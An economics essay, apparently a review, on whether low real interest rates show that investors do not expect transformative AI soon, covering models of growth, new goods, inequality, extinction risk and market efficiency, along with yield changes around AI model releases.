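Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* illustrates the second belief with a society whose only consumer good is horses. Each extra horse adds less to its owner's well-being, which approaches a ceiling. A middle-class person today is probably better off than anyone in that society could be, however many horses they owned, because horses can't do what modern medicine does. New products like modern medicine raise the ceiling, but a loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't, because people could already buy two loaves.

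In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly across all the products that exist, and marginal utility depends on how much of each they consume. If total consumption and the range of products both double, people consume the same amount of each product as before, and an extra dollar is worth as much to them as it was. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + θ(g − v)

where v is the yearly growth in the range of products. If v equals g, growth has no effect on the real rate.

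If growth were explosive, v would have to be extremely high to keep the real interest rate from rising. Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 30% a year. The real rate then stays at 2.8%, its level without AI in Chow and colleagues' model, only if the range of products grows by 28.2% a year. At that pace, the range would double in less than three years and grow twelvefold in ten, counting only products that no older product could replace.

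Estimates of θ already include the effect of new products arriving at their usual pace. Suppose the true θ is 2, consumption grows by 2% a year and the range of products grows by 1%. Growth then adds two points to the real rate, and an economist who overlooked new products would conclude that θ is 1. This may partly explain why the survey average is only 0.53. Cotra's forecast adds 2.4 points to the 30-year yield even when θ is 0.5. New products would therefore keep yields low only if AI created them faster, relative to consumption, than past growth has.

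The model also helps explain an old puzzle in finance, which is why people avoid risky investments as if θ were high but save for a richer future as if it were low. Trammell's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), explains that people can value extra consumption much less today and still save a lot because they expect better uses for the money later. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon, 2019) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which growth in the number of product groups makes people save more and lowers the safe rate.

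Nicholas Decker, whom Marginal Revolution quoted in January 2025, goes further by distinguishing growth that provides more of the same goods from growth that expands what people can consume. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve while their prices stay the same, Decker reasons, a dollar will be worth more in the future, so people will want to save more, and falling interest rates could be a sign that artificial general intelligence is coming.

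Better quality does not always make a dollar worth more. Suppose a new television costs the same as an old one but is as good as two. A dollar then buys twice as much, but people value each addition less because they already have twice as much. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel and a dollar is worth the same as before. If θ is 0.5, it is worth 41% more, and if θ is 2, it is worth half as much. So if θ is high, Decker's conclusion requires products that do something new.

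Trammell replied to this argument in a comment on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*. Trammell argued that new goods have historically "mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility as people get richer, and guessed that most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would also expect an extra dollar to matter less. If so, a low interest rate is still evidence, though not proof, that most investors do not expect AI soon. Trammell accepted that longer lives could be an exception. If AI made it possible to buy extra decades of life at a high price, even very rich people would have a strong reason to save.

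### Comparison with other people

People may also want to save despite rapid growth because they care how they compare with others. Someone who suddenly became three times richer might have little use for another dollar. But if everyone else will also be three times richer in 40 years, that dollar may still help this person keep up.

Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people care only about the difference between their own consumption and the average. Growth that raises everyone's consumption equally leaves this difference unchanged, so the real rate does not rise. They add that growth would still raise the rate if people cared about anything besides this comparison.

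Comparison with others removes the effect of growth on the real rate only if it takes a very particular form. Suppose people care about how far their consumption exceeds 90% of the average. When everyone's consumption doubles from 100 to 200, that margin doubles from 10 to 20, and marginal utility falls by as much as it would if nobody compared themselves with others. If people instead care about the ratio of their consumption to the average, an extra dollar improves that ratio half as much once everyone is twice as rich, so growth raises the real rate as if θ were 1.

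Habits can also depend on a person's own past. People who get used to a higher standard of living want more money to maintain it. Chow and colleagues report that higher growth still raises the real rate in models with such habits.

Even if new goods or comparison with others cancelled the effect of growth on yields, extinction risk would still raise them, though perhaps not by much. In the calculation based on Cotra's forecast, the 9% chance of extinction within 30 years would by itself add only 0.3 percentage points to the 30-year yield, which is too little to detect. We could then use yields to put an upper limit on the probability of extinction that investors had in mind, but could infer almost nothing about the growth they expected.

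### How to tell these beliefs from disbelief

Share prices may help to identify a fear of poverty. The equity premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds. In a disaster that people survive, shares usually lose much more than safe bonds, so a greater fear of such disasters should raise the premium. Disbelief in AI should not affect it. Chow and colleagues point out that the risk of extinction doesn't affect it either, because extinction would make shares and bonds equally worthless.

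Trammell suggested this test in 2023 and thought the premium had been rising, though weakly. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (2026) gives another reason to expect a rise. AI now affects so many share prices and jobs that investors find it harder to spread their risks. In Maresca's model, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted, the premium rises from 6% to over 20%. That change should be much easier to notice than a shortfall of a percentage point or two in bond yields.

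Nobody can observe the return that investors expect from shares. Suppose companies pay out 2% of their share price each year and safe bonds yield 3% after inflation. If investors expect payouts to grow by 3% a year, their expected return is 5% and the premium over bonds is two points. If they expect 6% growth, the premium is five points. An economist therefore has to assume how much growth investors expect in order to calculate the premium, but that expectation is what the test was supposed to reveal.

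AI shares complicate the test further. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who buy them as insurance against an AI boom that reduces their consumption. This demand raises the price of AI shares and lowers their expected return, so investors could be very anxious about AI even if the premium on these shares is low.

Company spending is another clue. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high, and the firms risk bankruptcy if expected profits do not grow to match the spending. Andrews and Farboodi say the results imply high expected growth with large uncertainty, a combination that could keep yields low. But the spending reflects the beliefs of a few technology firms and their backers, who may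 be far more optimistic than the typical holder of Treasury bonds.

Changes in yields are some evidence against growing uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi's model separates the effect of uncertainty from the effects of expected growth and extreme outcomes, and they find that uncertainty explains very little of the fall in yields around AI model releases. But their calculation assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve, so it could miss a small chance of ruin. It also measures changes around particular dates, while Trammell's objection is about the level of yields.

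A belief in new goods need not affect the equity premium. In Scanlon's model, the premium rises if the pace of improvement is uncertain, but investors could be confident of a steady stream of new products. Surveys might help more, since investors who hold this belief should forecast rapid growth, while those who don't believe in AI should not. But surveys may also fail if the growth does not appear in official statistics. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological progress could in principle speed up enormously with little change in measured GDP growth. Surveys would then have to ask investors both how fast they expect GDP to grow and how much they expect an extra dollar to be worth to them.

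## Unequal gains from AI and the price of safe bonds

Even if everyone gained equally from AI, people could keep saving because they fear poverty or want money for new products. Unequal gains provide a simpler reason to save, because people who expect to miss the gains do not expect to be richer even if national output soars.

A bond's price depends on marginal investors, those who would buy or sell a little more if the yield changed slightly. Suppose the owners of AI companies account for 30% of all consumption and workers for the other 70%. Next year the owners' income will rise by 20% and the workers' will fall by 1.4%, so total income will rise by 5%. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, owners want to borrow at any rate below 21%, and workers want to lend at any rate above −0.4%. If they can trade freely, the owners borrow until both groups' consumption grows by 5%, and the rate settles at 6%, as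 it would if everyone gained equally. But if nobody will lend to the owners, and they have no bonds to sell, workers compete for the few safe bonds available and the rate falls to −0.4%.

Inequality therefore lowers the rate only if the winners cannot borrow against their future gains or the losers cannot insure against their losses. For example, no insurer sells a policy that pays out when a worker loses a job to AI. Economists call markets incomplete when people cannot trade away such risks.

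### The Ramsey rule with uninsured income

Chow and colleagues give a version of the Ramsey rule for incomplete markets, based on Iván Werning's benchmark model:

r = ρ + θg − γ

Here γ (gamma) is positive and reflects the uninsured risk facing the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. Suppose that person has a 2% chance of losing half of next year's consumption. With θ = 1, the loss would double marginal utility, so γ is about two percentage points. If the prospect of AI raises the chance of loss to 5%, γ rises to almost five points. The increase is enough to cancel the effect of three extra points of growth.

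Werning keeps γ fixed as growth changes, but Chow and colleagues also describe a version by Adrien Auclert, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub, in which some people's incomes respond more strongly than others' to changes in total income. They conclude that growth still raises the rate. This holds only if the marginal saver's own income rises with the total, and AI that replaced workers could break that link. It is then clearer to write the rule as

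r = ρ + θgₘ − γ

where gₘ is the growth in consumption that the marginal saver expects. National growth drops out of the formula and matters only through its effect on gₘ and γ.

### A race to own capital

In Maresca's 2025 model, unequal gains raise interest rates. All households start with the same wealth and beliefs. When AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI replaces all human labour. The wages that workers used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more of these wages than the average household.

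Maresca took arrival probabilities from Cotra's forecasts and Metaculus, and compared the baseline with a case in which every household gets an equal share of the AI wages and so has no need to compete for them.

| Source of arrival probabilities | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
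| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

The race raises the interest rate above the return on productive capital, whereas the two are equal in the standard model. A household that buys a machine gets the machine's ordinary return and a larger claim on future AI wages, while one that lends its money gets only interest. Households will lend only if the interest makes up for the claim they forgo, so the interest rate equals the return on capital plus the value of that claim. The claim is worth more if AI is likely to arrive within the year, so the Metaculus probabilities, which put more weight on early dates, lead to the higher one-year rate.

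Households save about 80% of output to get ahead, and the extra capital drives down its ordinary return. This saving doesn't lower the interest rate as it normally would, because all of it goes into capital and none into loans. Since everyone saves the same amount, nobody's share grows, and Maresca compares the outcome to a prisoner's dilemma. A stronger link between wealth and AI wages adds little to the interest rate. With the Metaculus probabilities, the one-year rate reaches only 18.5% even if a household's share of AI wages rises with the fourth power of its capital.

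The result depends on assuming that bonds do not count in the race. If a household could sell its bonds and buy AI companies just in time, or if any kind of wealth gave it political influence over who controls AI, bonds would carry a similar claim. Lenders would then need less compensation or none, and the rush to save could lower interest rates along with the return on capital. Maresca also concedes that a saving rate of 80% is extreme. Real borrowing limits and differences in belief would weaken the race. The model also keeps the total amount of AI labour fixed, although companies can build more data centres.

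If most investors believed in such a race, the effect on yields would be easy to see. The US 30-year real yield of 3.19% in late November 2026 was about nine percentage points below the model's figures.

### Bondholders who miss the gains

In Maresca's 2026 paper, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, the ordinary Ramsey rule would give a safe rate of 12% at 11% growth.

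The sign changes because the people who price safe bonds no longer share in the average gains. In the 2025 model, every household owns the same amount of capital, so AI makes them all richer together. In the 2026 model, households differ. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI can move wealth towards people who invest in risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds miss the capital gains or see their labour lose value. Their consumption can then fall while national consumption rises. If they faced no risk, they would accept a safe rate of zero only if they expected their consumption to shrink by 1% a year. With uninsured risk, they could accept that rate even if they expected some growth.

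The shareholders, who do expect to grow richer, could in principle borrow from the bondholders and push the rate back up. The rise in the model's equity premium from 6% to over 20% suggests why they might not. If shareholders' consumption moves in line with share prices, the bell-curve formula for uncertain growth implies that caution lowers the safe rate by half the premium times θ. A rise in the premium from 6% to 20% therefore lowers the rate by 7θ percentage points, while nine extra points of growth raise it by 9θ. This is a rough check rather than Maresca's own calculation, and shareholders would expect faster growth than the average. But it shows that people can expect to be much richer and still hesitate to borrow, since they would have to repay the debt even if AI failed to deliver the expected growth.

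In Wachter and Wachter's model, risk also offsets much of the effect of growth on the safe rate, but does not reverse it. They infer long-term growth of about 7% a year, which raises the safe rate by half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points.

Bondholders and shareholders are probably not such separate groups. Many households own no shares, and Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research in which different people price safe and risky assets for this reason. But Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, traced American savings through banks and funds to their final use and found that rich households had built up large claims on government and household debt. A rich household that holds both Treasury bonds and AI shares can sell the bonds if their yield is too low, so as long as it still holds some, its financial prospects help set their price.

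### Rich households that save more

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a way for AI to lower rates without making bondholders poorer. In Caballero's account, AI capital takes over workers' tasks, so a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, who save more of it than workers would. If 10% of national income moved from people who save 5% of what they earn to people who save 40%, national saving would rise by 3.5% of income. The extra saving lowers the return investors require, which supports high share prices and further investment in AI.

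The simple Ramsey rule has no such effect, because it assumes that people's desire to save depends on how fast their consumption will grow, not on how rich they already are. In Caballero's model, capital owners' saving rate rises with their wealth, roughly as if they became more patient. Some people may save this way because they enjoy being wealthy or want to leave money to their heirs.

Recent history offers some support. Mian and colleagues found that the top 1% of Americans had greatly increased their saving over 40 years. The extra saving went with more borrowing by the government and everyone else, rather than more investment, as one would expect if rich people wanted safe assets. An AI boom would be different, at least at first, because companies would want those savings to build data centres.

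Caballero's model includes this demand, whose effect on rates changes over time. During the boom, optimism raises share prices and investment, and the real rate rises until capital owners are willing to postpone consumption to fund that investment. The rate ends up lower only if the economy accumulates enough capital to sustain the new state without the optimism. Workers' wages are then higher, even though their share of income has fallen. If investors lose confidence before that point, the economy returns to its old state.

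A long bond covers both phases. Suppose investors expect the short-term real rate to be one percentage point higher than normal for ten years and one point lower for the next 20. The 10-year yield would rise by one point and the 30-year yield would fall by a third of a point, whereas the prospect of explosive growth should raise both.

A similar shift in income can also lower the natural rate by weakening consumer spending, as in one of the BIS scenarios. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find that a central bank can turn the resulting slump into a boom by cutting its policy rate, unless that rate is already close to zero.

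### AI as an uninsurable disaster

In Chen's *Hedging the Singularity*, AI is a disaster for the typical investor even though it makes the world richer. A sudden advance raises total consumption by 50% but halves the investor's share, leaving them with 75% of their earlier consumption. They would like to insure against this loss by owning the AI companies that gain, but founders and early backers hold much of that equity, and some of the companies do not exist yet. Publicly traded AI shares provide only partial insurance. If the chance of such an advance is 1% each year, these shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

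Chen prices shares rather than bonds, but the same assumptions also imply a safe rate. With θ = 4, losing a quarter of consumption makes an extra dollar about 3.2 times as valuable to the investor. If the event has a 1% yearly chance and extinction is impossible, this lowers the safe rate by about 2.1 percentage points. With the same change in total output, an investor who kept their old share of it would become 50% richer. An extra dollar would then be a fifth as valuable to them, and the event would raise the safe rate by about 0.8 points.

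The risk of extinction makes the rate fall less, because no one would be alive to collect on the bonds. But the rate would rise only if extinction made up more than two thirds of all such events. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the model's other assumptions imply a safe rate of almost 13% even without AI.

AI agents generated the model and most of the paper from Chen's specification. In a preface, Chen points out some mathematical errors. One is in a proposition about when investors would want to block AI, which Chen says is incorrect as written. The link between lost consumption and the value of safe assets does not depend on that proposition.

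### The reply from wealth and rapid growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give two replies to the objection that AI's gains might be unequal. First, investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, so a person with $100 million to invest counts for 10,000 times as much as one with $10,000, and wealthy people own most shares and would probably gain from AI. Second, growth of 30% a year is so fast that it would have to benefit nearly everyone.

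The table shows what fraction of its former share of total consumption a group must keep to be as well off as before growth sped up. The lower growth rates come from Maresca's 2026 paper and the median Metaculus forecast for the five years after artificial general intelligence arrives.

| Yearly growth | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |
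| 11% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 7.4% | 70% | 49% | 24% |

At 30% annual growth, a group that lost nine tenths of its share over ten years would still be better off than before, but at 11% it would be worse off if it lost two thirds. The reply is therefore much stronger for the explosive growth that Chow and colleagues have in mind than for the growth in Maresca's 2026 model.

If AI could do all work cheaply, wages could collapse, and people who owned nothing could lose almost all of their share of output. Chen considers an advance that multiplies output by ten but leaves the typical investor with a twentieth of their former share, so their consumption halves. Redistribution could easily reverse this. With a 30% tax on the AI owners, the investor ends up with 3.5 times their original consumption, even though more than a quarter of the revenue is wasted. In this case, the reply fails only if investors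 expect both extreme concentration and very little redistribution.

The part about wealth is less secure, because wealth counts only if investors can move it into or out of bonds. In Chen's model, the AI owners do not set the prices of public assets, so their wealth does not count. Real founders can sell some of their shares or borrow against them, which would give them at least some influence on prices. The findings of Mian and colleagues favour the reply over Maresca's 2026 model, because they show that the rich hold claims on government debt. But the rich might keep those bonds despite low yields if they want protection against a collapse in their AI shares.

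Neither part of the reply answers Caballero. Giving more weight to the wealthy makes rates fall further, because the wealthy save more as they get richer, and the long-run rate in Caballero's model is lower even though workers also gain. But the model describes an investment boom rather than growth of 30% a year, and demand for investment during growth that fast might keep rates high for a long time. In Maresca's 2025 model, the fear of missing the gains raises rates, so no reply is needed.

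### What bondholders own and expect to earn

Predicting whether AI would raise or lower yields requires comparing what marginal bondholders expect to lose in wages with what they expect to gain from capital. The next table shows how many times larger a household's income from capital must become to match its total income without AI, if AI halves or eliminates wages.

| Share of income from capital without AI | If wages halve | If wages disappear |
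|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2 times |

A household that owns AI shares might easily pass these thresholds, while one whose only capital is a house and some bonds probably would not. Pension funds complicate the comparison because they own both shares and bonds on behalf of people who live mainly on wages. Foreign investors also complicate it because they own many Treasury bonds but may live in countries that gain little from AI.

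Researchers can trace much of the ownership of public shares and government debt, as Mian and colleagues did. It is harder to find out who will own AI companies that are still private or do not exist yet, and what bondholders expect to happen to their wages and taxes. If Caballero is right, one would also need to know how much of any gain they would save.

Knowing what bondholders expect on average would not be enough either, because the fear of a loss can outweigh the hope of a larger gain. If bondholders with θ = 1 thought AI would either double or halve their consumption, the yield would rise only if they thought the chance of doubling was above two thirds.

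## Whether investors who expect early AI can move bond prices

Even if yields measured investors' beliefs about AI perfectly, those beliefs could be wrong. The argument for late AI therefore needs its fourth premise, that bond prices reflect well-informed beliefs about the future. This premise holds only if the people who understand AI best have a reason to trade on what they know and enough money to affect prices.

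### The case for trusting bond prices

Anyone who spots a pricing error in a large market can make a lot of money from it. Chow and colleagues estimated that $1 trillion was at stake in US Treasury bonds. They based this estimate on duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point.

The duration rule overstates losses on long bonds, because each further rise in yield lowers the price by less. If yields rose by the three points that Cotra's forecast implied, the rule would give a 60% loss for a fund of long-term TIPS with a duration of 20 years, but a single payment due in 20 years would lose only about 45%. A trader who short-sold $100 million of such bonds before the rise would still make about $45 million. Nobody could collect the whole trillion, since short-selling on that scale would push prices down. According to the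 efficient market hypothesis, traders would correct the error through this selling.

Investors have sometimes worked out facts that officials did not yet know or were keeping secret. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, they seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information was public. In 1954, Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence think tank RAND, noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of other candidate metals were flat. He wrote a paper identifying lithium as the bomb material. RAND's leadership apparently knew this was correct and suppressed the paper.

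Halperin gave another example on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2025. Suresh Naidu and co-authors found that shares in companies that stood to gain from CIA-backed coups earned unusually high returns before the coups, probably because insiders traded on leaks. A secret AI project might leak in the same way. But Halperin warned against reading too much into such stories, since people rarely retell the ones in which investors lost money.

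In each of these cases, somebody already knew the answer, it concerned particular companies, and a correct guess could pay off within months. But nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a correct guess may take decades to pay off.

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic may be a closer parallel, but readers of the original post disagreed about it. US shares began to crash only on 20 February 2020, although people on the forum had been warning about the virus since late January. One reader saw this as a clear failure by investors. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have reacted as soon as there was good evidence of international spread. A third noted that someone who bought the S&P 500 index on 20 February 2020 would have been up 20% in January 2023, which makes it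 less obvious that shares had been too expensive.

### Testing the market and the model together

The readers could not settle the Covid question because they had no agreed measure of what shares should have cost. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, which Eugene Fama described in 1970. To test whether a price is right, one must compare it with the price a model implies. If the two differ, either investors or the model may be wrong.

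The same problem affects the bond argument. Chow and colleagues blamed the simplicity of their model for the gap between its yield without AI, 2.8%, and the actual 1.6%. Someone who expects early AI can give the same explanation for the larger gap between the actual yield and the 5.9% that the model predicts under Cotra's forecast. They could say that investors do expect AI but the model is wrong about how they save.

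In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues treat the correlation between real yields and later growth as evidence that investors' growth forecasts were rational. This is also a joint test, because yields predict growth only if investors both forecast growth reasonably well and save less when they expect more of it. The result supports both claims for ordinary growth over 10 to 20 years, but it cannot show that investors would foresee a break with all past experience.

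Little direct evidence exists on how well investors forecast distant events, and Chow and colleagues call for tests of this. Halperin argues that shareholders must already think far ahead, because much of a typical share's value comes from dividends more than ten years away. However, shareholders can correct their forecasts every few months, when companies report profits, while someone forecasting transformative AI may get no such feedback until shortly before it arrives.

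### Shorting bonds and borrowing to spend

An investor who expects early AI can profit from low yields in two ways, which have different weaknesses.

Short-selling bonds makes money only if yields rise, which requires other investors to change their minds or AI to start affecting the economy. Some people have made this bet, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote publicly about having a short position in 30-year government bonds. But the position can lose a lot of money before yields rise. The 30-year real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022. If it had then fallen back to −0.4%, bonds with a duration of 20 years would have gained about 49%, and a short seller would have lost that much. Brokers demand more collateral as losses grow, so an investor who was right about AI could still have to close the position at a loss.

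Borrowing to spend now does not depend on anyone else's beliefs. In Chow and colleagues' model, a person who accepted Cotra's forecast in 2022 should have been willing to borrow for 30 years at any real rate below 5.9%. The US government could borrow at 1.6%, but ordinary people pay more, and few can get a long loan without a house or other property as security. Philanthropists have more use for such loans, since AI safety work can use far more money than one person needs to live on.

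For an individual, the gain from spending early is small. Suppose someone has savings and future earnings worth $3 million and plans to spend $60,000 a year for 50 years, then learns that there is a 50% chance of human extinction in five years. With θ = 1, no impatience and no interest, the best response is to spend about $109,000 a year for the first five years and about $55,000 a year after that if humanity survives. Switching to this plan benefits the person only as much as spending 3% more in every year of the old plan would. Interest on a loan or the trouble of changing plans could easily cancel the benefit.

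People who followed the model would therefore save much less, but those who ignored it would lose little. One objection to the original post was that people facing possible extinction might not spend more. They could reason that their choices matter only if humanity survives, and so plan for survival. This reasoning ignores what they could enjoy before extinction, but the example shows that the mistake would do them little harm.

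Halperin reports that some people in San Francisco who expect transformative AI have stopped saving for their children's education, while others save more because the future is so uncertain. The economist Anton Korinek told an interviewer about putting less into a college fund.

Even people determined to spend more would struggle to affect world interest rates. The world saves at least $25 trillion a year. If ten million people each spent an extra $50,000 a year, they would reduce that by at most 2%. A billionaire who expected the world to end could hardly consume enough to affect rates. Companies can borrow on a much larger scale. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that Meta had issued a bond of about $27 billion, which he believed to be the largest ever by a company with a good credit rating. But expecting profits from AI is reason enough for a company to borrow like this, and AI could be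 profitable without causing explosive growth or extinction.

### Whether the profit comes in time

The most common objection to the short trade is that it pays off only once transformative AI arrives, when a successful short seller will be either dead or too rich to care about the money. An investor who foresees this has no reason to make the bet, so yields can stay low even if well-informed people expect AI soon.

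For aligned AI, this objection is mostly wrong. If everyone realised that growth of 30% a year was about to begin, the price of a 30-year bond would fall almost to zero at once. Short sellers could collect their profit that day, when people were no richer than the day before and an extra dollar was still worth as much. It would take several years of rapid growth for the money to lose most of its value. (Short sellers would still depend on their brokers to pay them during a financial upheaval.)

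For unaligned AI, whether shorting bonds pays off depends on how much warning people get. If the danger becomes obvious a few years in advance, others will want to save less, yields will rise and short sellers will have time to spend their gains. If an AI takes over without warning, short sellers get nothing. Chow and colleagues reply that this scenario makes the short trade pointless only for someone who expects a sudden takeover and doubts that investors would foresee it.

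Their reply shows that the short trade could pay off, but not that it is attractive. Suppose a short seller makes 45% when yields rise by three percentage points. That is about 13% a year if the rise takes three years, but only 2.5% a year if it takes 15, and yields may swing widely in the meantime. Economists call the obstacles that keep traders from correcting a wrong price "limits to arbitrage." Halperin accepts that these obstacles are more severe for trades that pay off slowly. In betting markets on US presidential elections, for example, candidates with no real chance can have implausibly good odds four years before the vote, because few people want to tie up money that long to bet against them.

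Professional traders often have even shorter horizons. One reader of the post wrote that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street would use the firm's money for a bet on interest rates that might last years, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and find backers willing to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI shares have also been a more profitable way to bet on AI than bonds. Halperin said in 2025 that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 1,000% since the post appeared. Investors who expected early AI and wanted the highest return had good reason to buy AI shares and ignore bonds. Their beliefs would then have raised share prices long before affecting yields. Buying shares makes sense only for people who expect AI companies to make profits before any catastrophe, but that probably includes most investors who take AI seriously.

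### How much money the believers have

Bond prices can also be wrong because the people who expect early AI have too little money to move them. If all investors were equally willing to take risks, yields would settle near the average of their views, weighted by wealth. Suppose investors with 1% of the money think the 30-year yield should be three percentage points higher, and everyone else thinks the current yield is right. The yield would then rise by only three basis points. If the investors who expect early AI were willing to bet ten times as much per dollar of wealth as everyone else, it would rise by 28 basis points.

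Halperin emphasises that the marginal trader, whose beliefs set the price, is probably better informed than average. People who have studied a question closely tend to bet more on it. But this makes prices accurate only if informed traders have enough money to outweigh those who disagree. Otherwise, the others will buy every bond the informed traders sell, and the marginal trader will be someone who has not thought about AI.

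The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the original post, expects interest rates to rise once bond traders take AI seriously. His hedge fund reportedly managed about $1.5 billion in 2025, less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion that investors held in Treasury bonds when the post appeared. By the rule of thumb above, the fund could have moved yields by only about a quarter of a basis point, even with all its money in bonds and ten times the usual appetite for risk. Successful investors gain influence as their wealth grows, but even if the fund repeated its reported 47% return every year, it would take 18 years to grow a thousandfold.

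Yields could rise much faster if other investors changed their minds, even without heavy trading. If public news convinced everyone at once, buyers would offer less for bonds. In 2025, Halperin thought that ideas about transformative AI were spreading through the financial industry but had not yet changed its main forecasts. The average ten-year growth forecast of banks and consultancies was roughly unchanged, although some forecasters had become much more optimistic.

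### Who gains from estimating the risk of extinction

A comment on the stock-price appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish raises a problem that more money would not solve. Most traders manage other people's savings, and their clients reward them for picking investments that do well, not for working out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. A client might still want to know this when deciding how much to spend.

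Suppose the true chance of extinction within 30 years is 10%, but bond prices imply only 1%. A 30-year bond is then about 10% too expensive. A trader who knows this and sells the bond short can make money if others raise their estimates of the risk before it matures. If they never do, the trader cannot profit. If humanity survives, the bond pays in full and the trader ends up slightly worse off than those who ignored the risk. If humanity goes extinct, the trader will not be alive to collect any gain.

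Markets usually become better informed because good forecasters make money and can then place larger bets. This holds for forecasters who correctly expect explosive growth. But those who correctly expect sudden extinction lose money for as long as markets are open, which leaves them with less to bet. So there is more reason to trust bond prices as a forecast of growth than of extinction.

### What happened to the short trade

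Anyone who followed the post's advice and shorted long-term TIPS has probably made money. The next table shows estimated results for bonds with a constant 20-year duration, based on the change in the 30-year real yield. The last column adds the real interest that bondholders earned, assuming yields rose steadily. Actual funds will have done somewhat better or worse.

| Period | Change in 30-year real yield | Price change due to yields | Bondholder's return after inflation |
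|---|---|---|---|
| During 2022 | −0.4% to 1.6% | −33% | −32% |
| End of 2022 to 31 March 2026 | 1.6% to 2.75% | −21% | −15% |
| End of 2022 to late November 2026 | 1.6% to 3.19% | −27% | −20% |

A short seller owes the bond's interest and inflation adjustment to whoever lent the bond, but earns interest on the cash from the sale. If the amounts owed and earned roughly cancelled out, the profit by late November 2026 was about 27% of the amount shorted, or a little over 6% a year before fees.

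A short seller gains from any rise in yields, so this profit does not show that beliefs about AI caused the rise. The trade would have made even more in 2022, and Chow and colleagues attributed that year's rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Halperin thinks monetary policy probably also explains the later rise, while Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* points to government borrowing and a loss of confidence in US policy. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell on average around major AI model releases, so some news about AI seems to have cost short sellers money.

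### What a low yield shows if investors are badly informed

If only the fourth premise fails, a low yield still shows that bond investors, weighted by how much money they hold in bonds, do not on average expect transformative AI soon. But it is little evidence of whether they are right. Some of that money also belongs to pension funds and central banks that buy bonds to meet legal requirements or manage currencies, whatever they think about AI.

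How much a forecaster should learn from low yields depends on how likely investors are to overlook AI if it is coming. Suppose the forecaster initially gives a 50% chance to transformative AI within ten years. Yields will certainly be low if it is not coming, but they will also be low if it is coming and investors have missed it.

| Chance that investors would miss it | Forecast after seeing low yields |
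|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |

Someone who expects a gradual boom should probably choose a figure near the top of the table, because investors would see growth speeding up and could profit from it. For those who fear a sudden takeover, a figure near the bottom makes more sense, and low yields need barely change their forecast. Halperin himself does not defer entirely to the market. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he considered transformative AI substantially more likely than market prices implied, and that he had moved at least half of his research time to the economics of AI.

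## How Treasury yields move around AI model releases

Changes in yields over a few weeks may reveal more about investors' beliefs than the level of yields does, because economists can measure a change without knowing the baseline. Suppose news about AI leads investors to raise their estimate of the yearly arrival probability from 1% to 1.5%. By the shortcut, the real yield rises by about half a percentage point, whether the baseline is 0.7% (a rise from 1.7% to 2.2%) or 2.8% (a rise from 3.8% to 4.3%).

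Comparing yields before and after a model release works only if other influences on yields stay the same over those weeks. The age of the population hardly changes in a few weeks, but inflation reports, central bank decisions and wars can move yields within minutes. An economist therefore has to average over many pieces of AI news and hope that the other influences cancel out.

### Thirty release dates

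Andrews and Farboodi treated the release dates of major AI models as days when investors probably learned something about AI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Sixteen of them fall in 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that ranked most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers.

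The study measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it, then repeated this with 30 trading days (about six weeks) on either side. The windows start before the release because some people see a model before the public does. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Many of the windows overlap. On 8 August 2025, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 had been out for three trading days and GPT-5 for one. Andrews and Farboodi treat that day's change in yields as the sum of a typical third-day effect and a typical first-day effect. They use a regression to estimate the typical effect of each day in the window, then add up these effects. This assumes that all releases affect yields the same way, which is unlikely, but ignoring the overlap would be worse.

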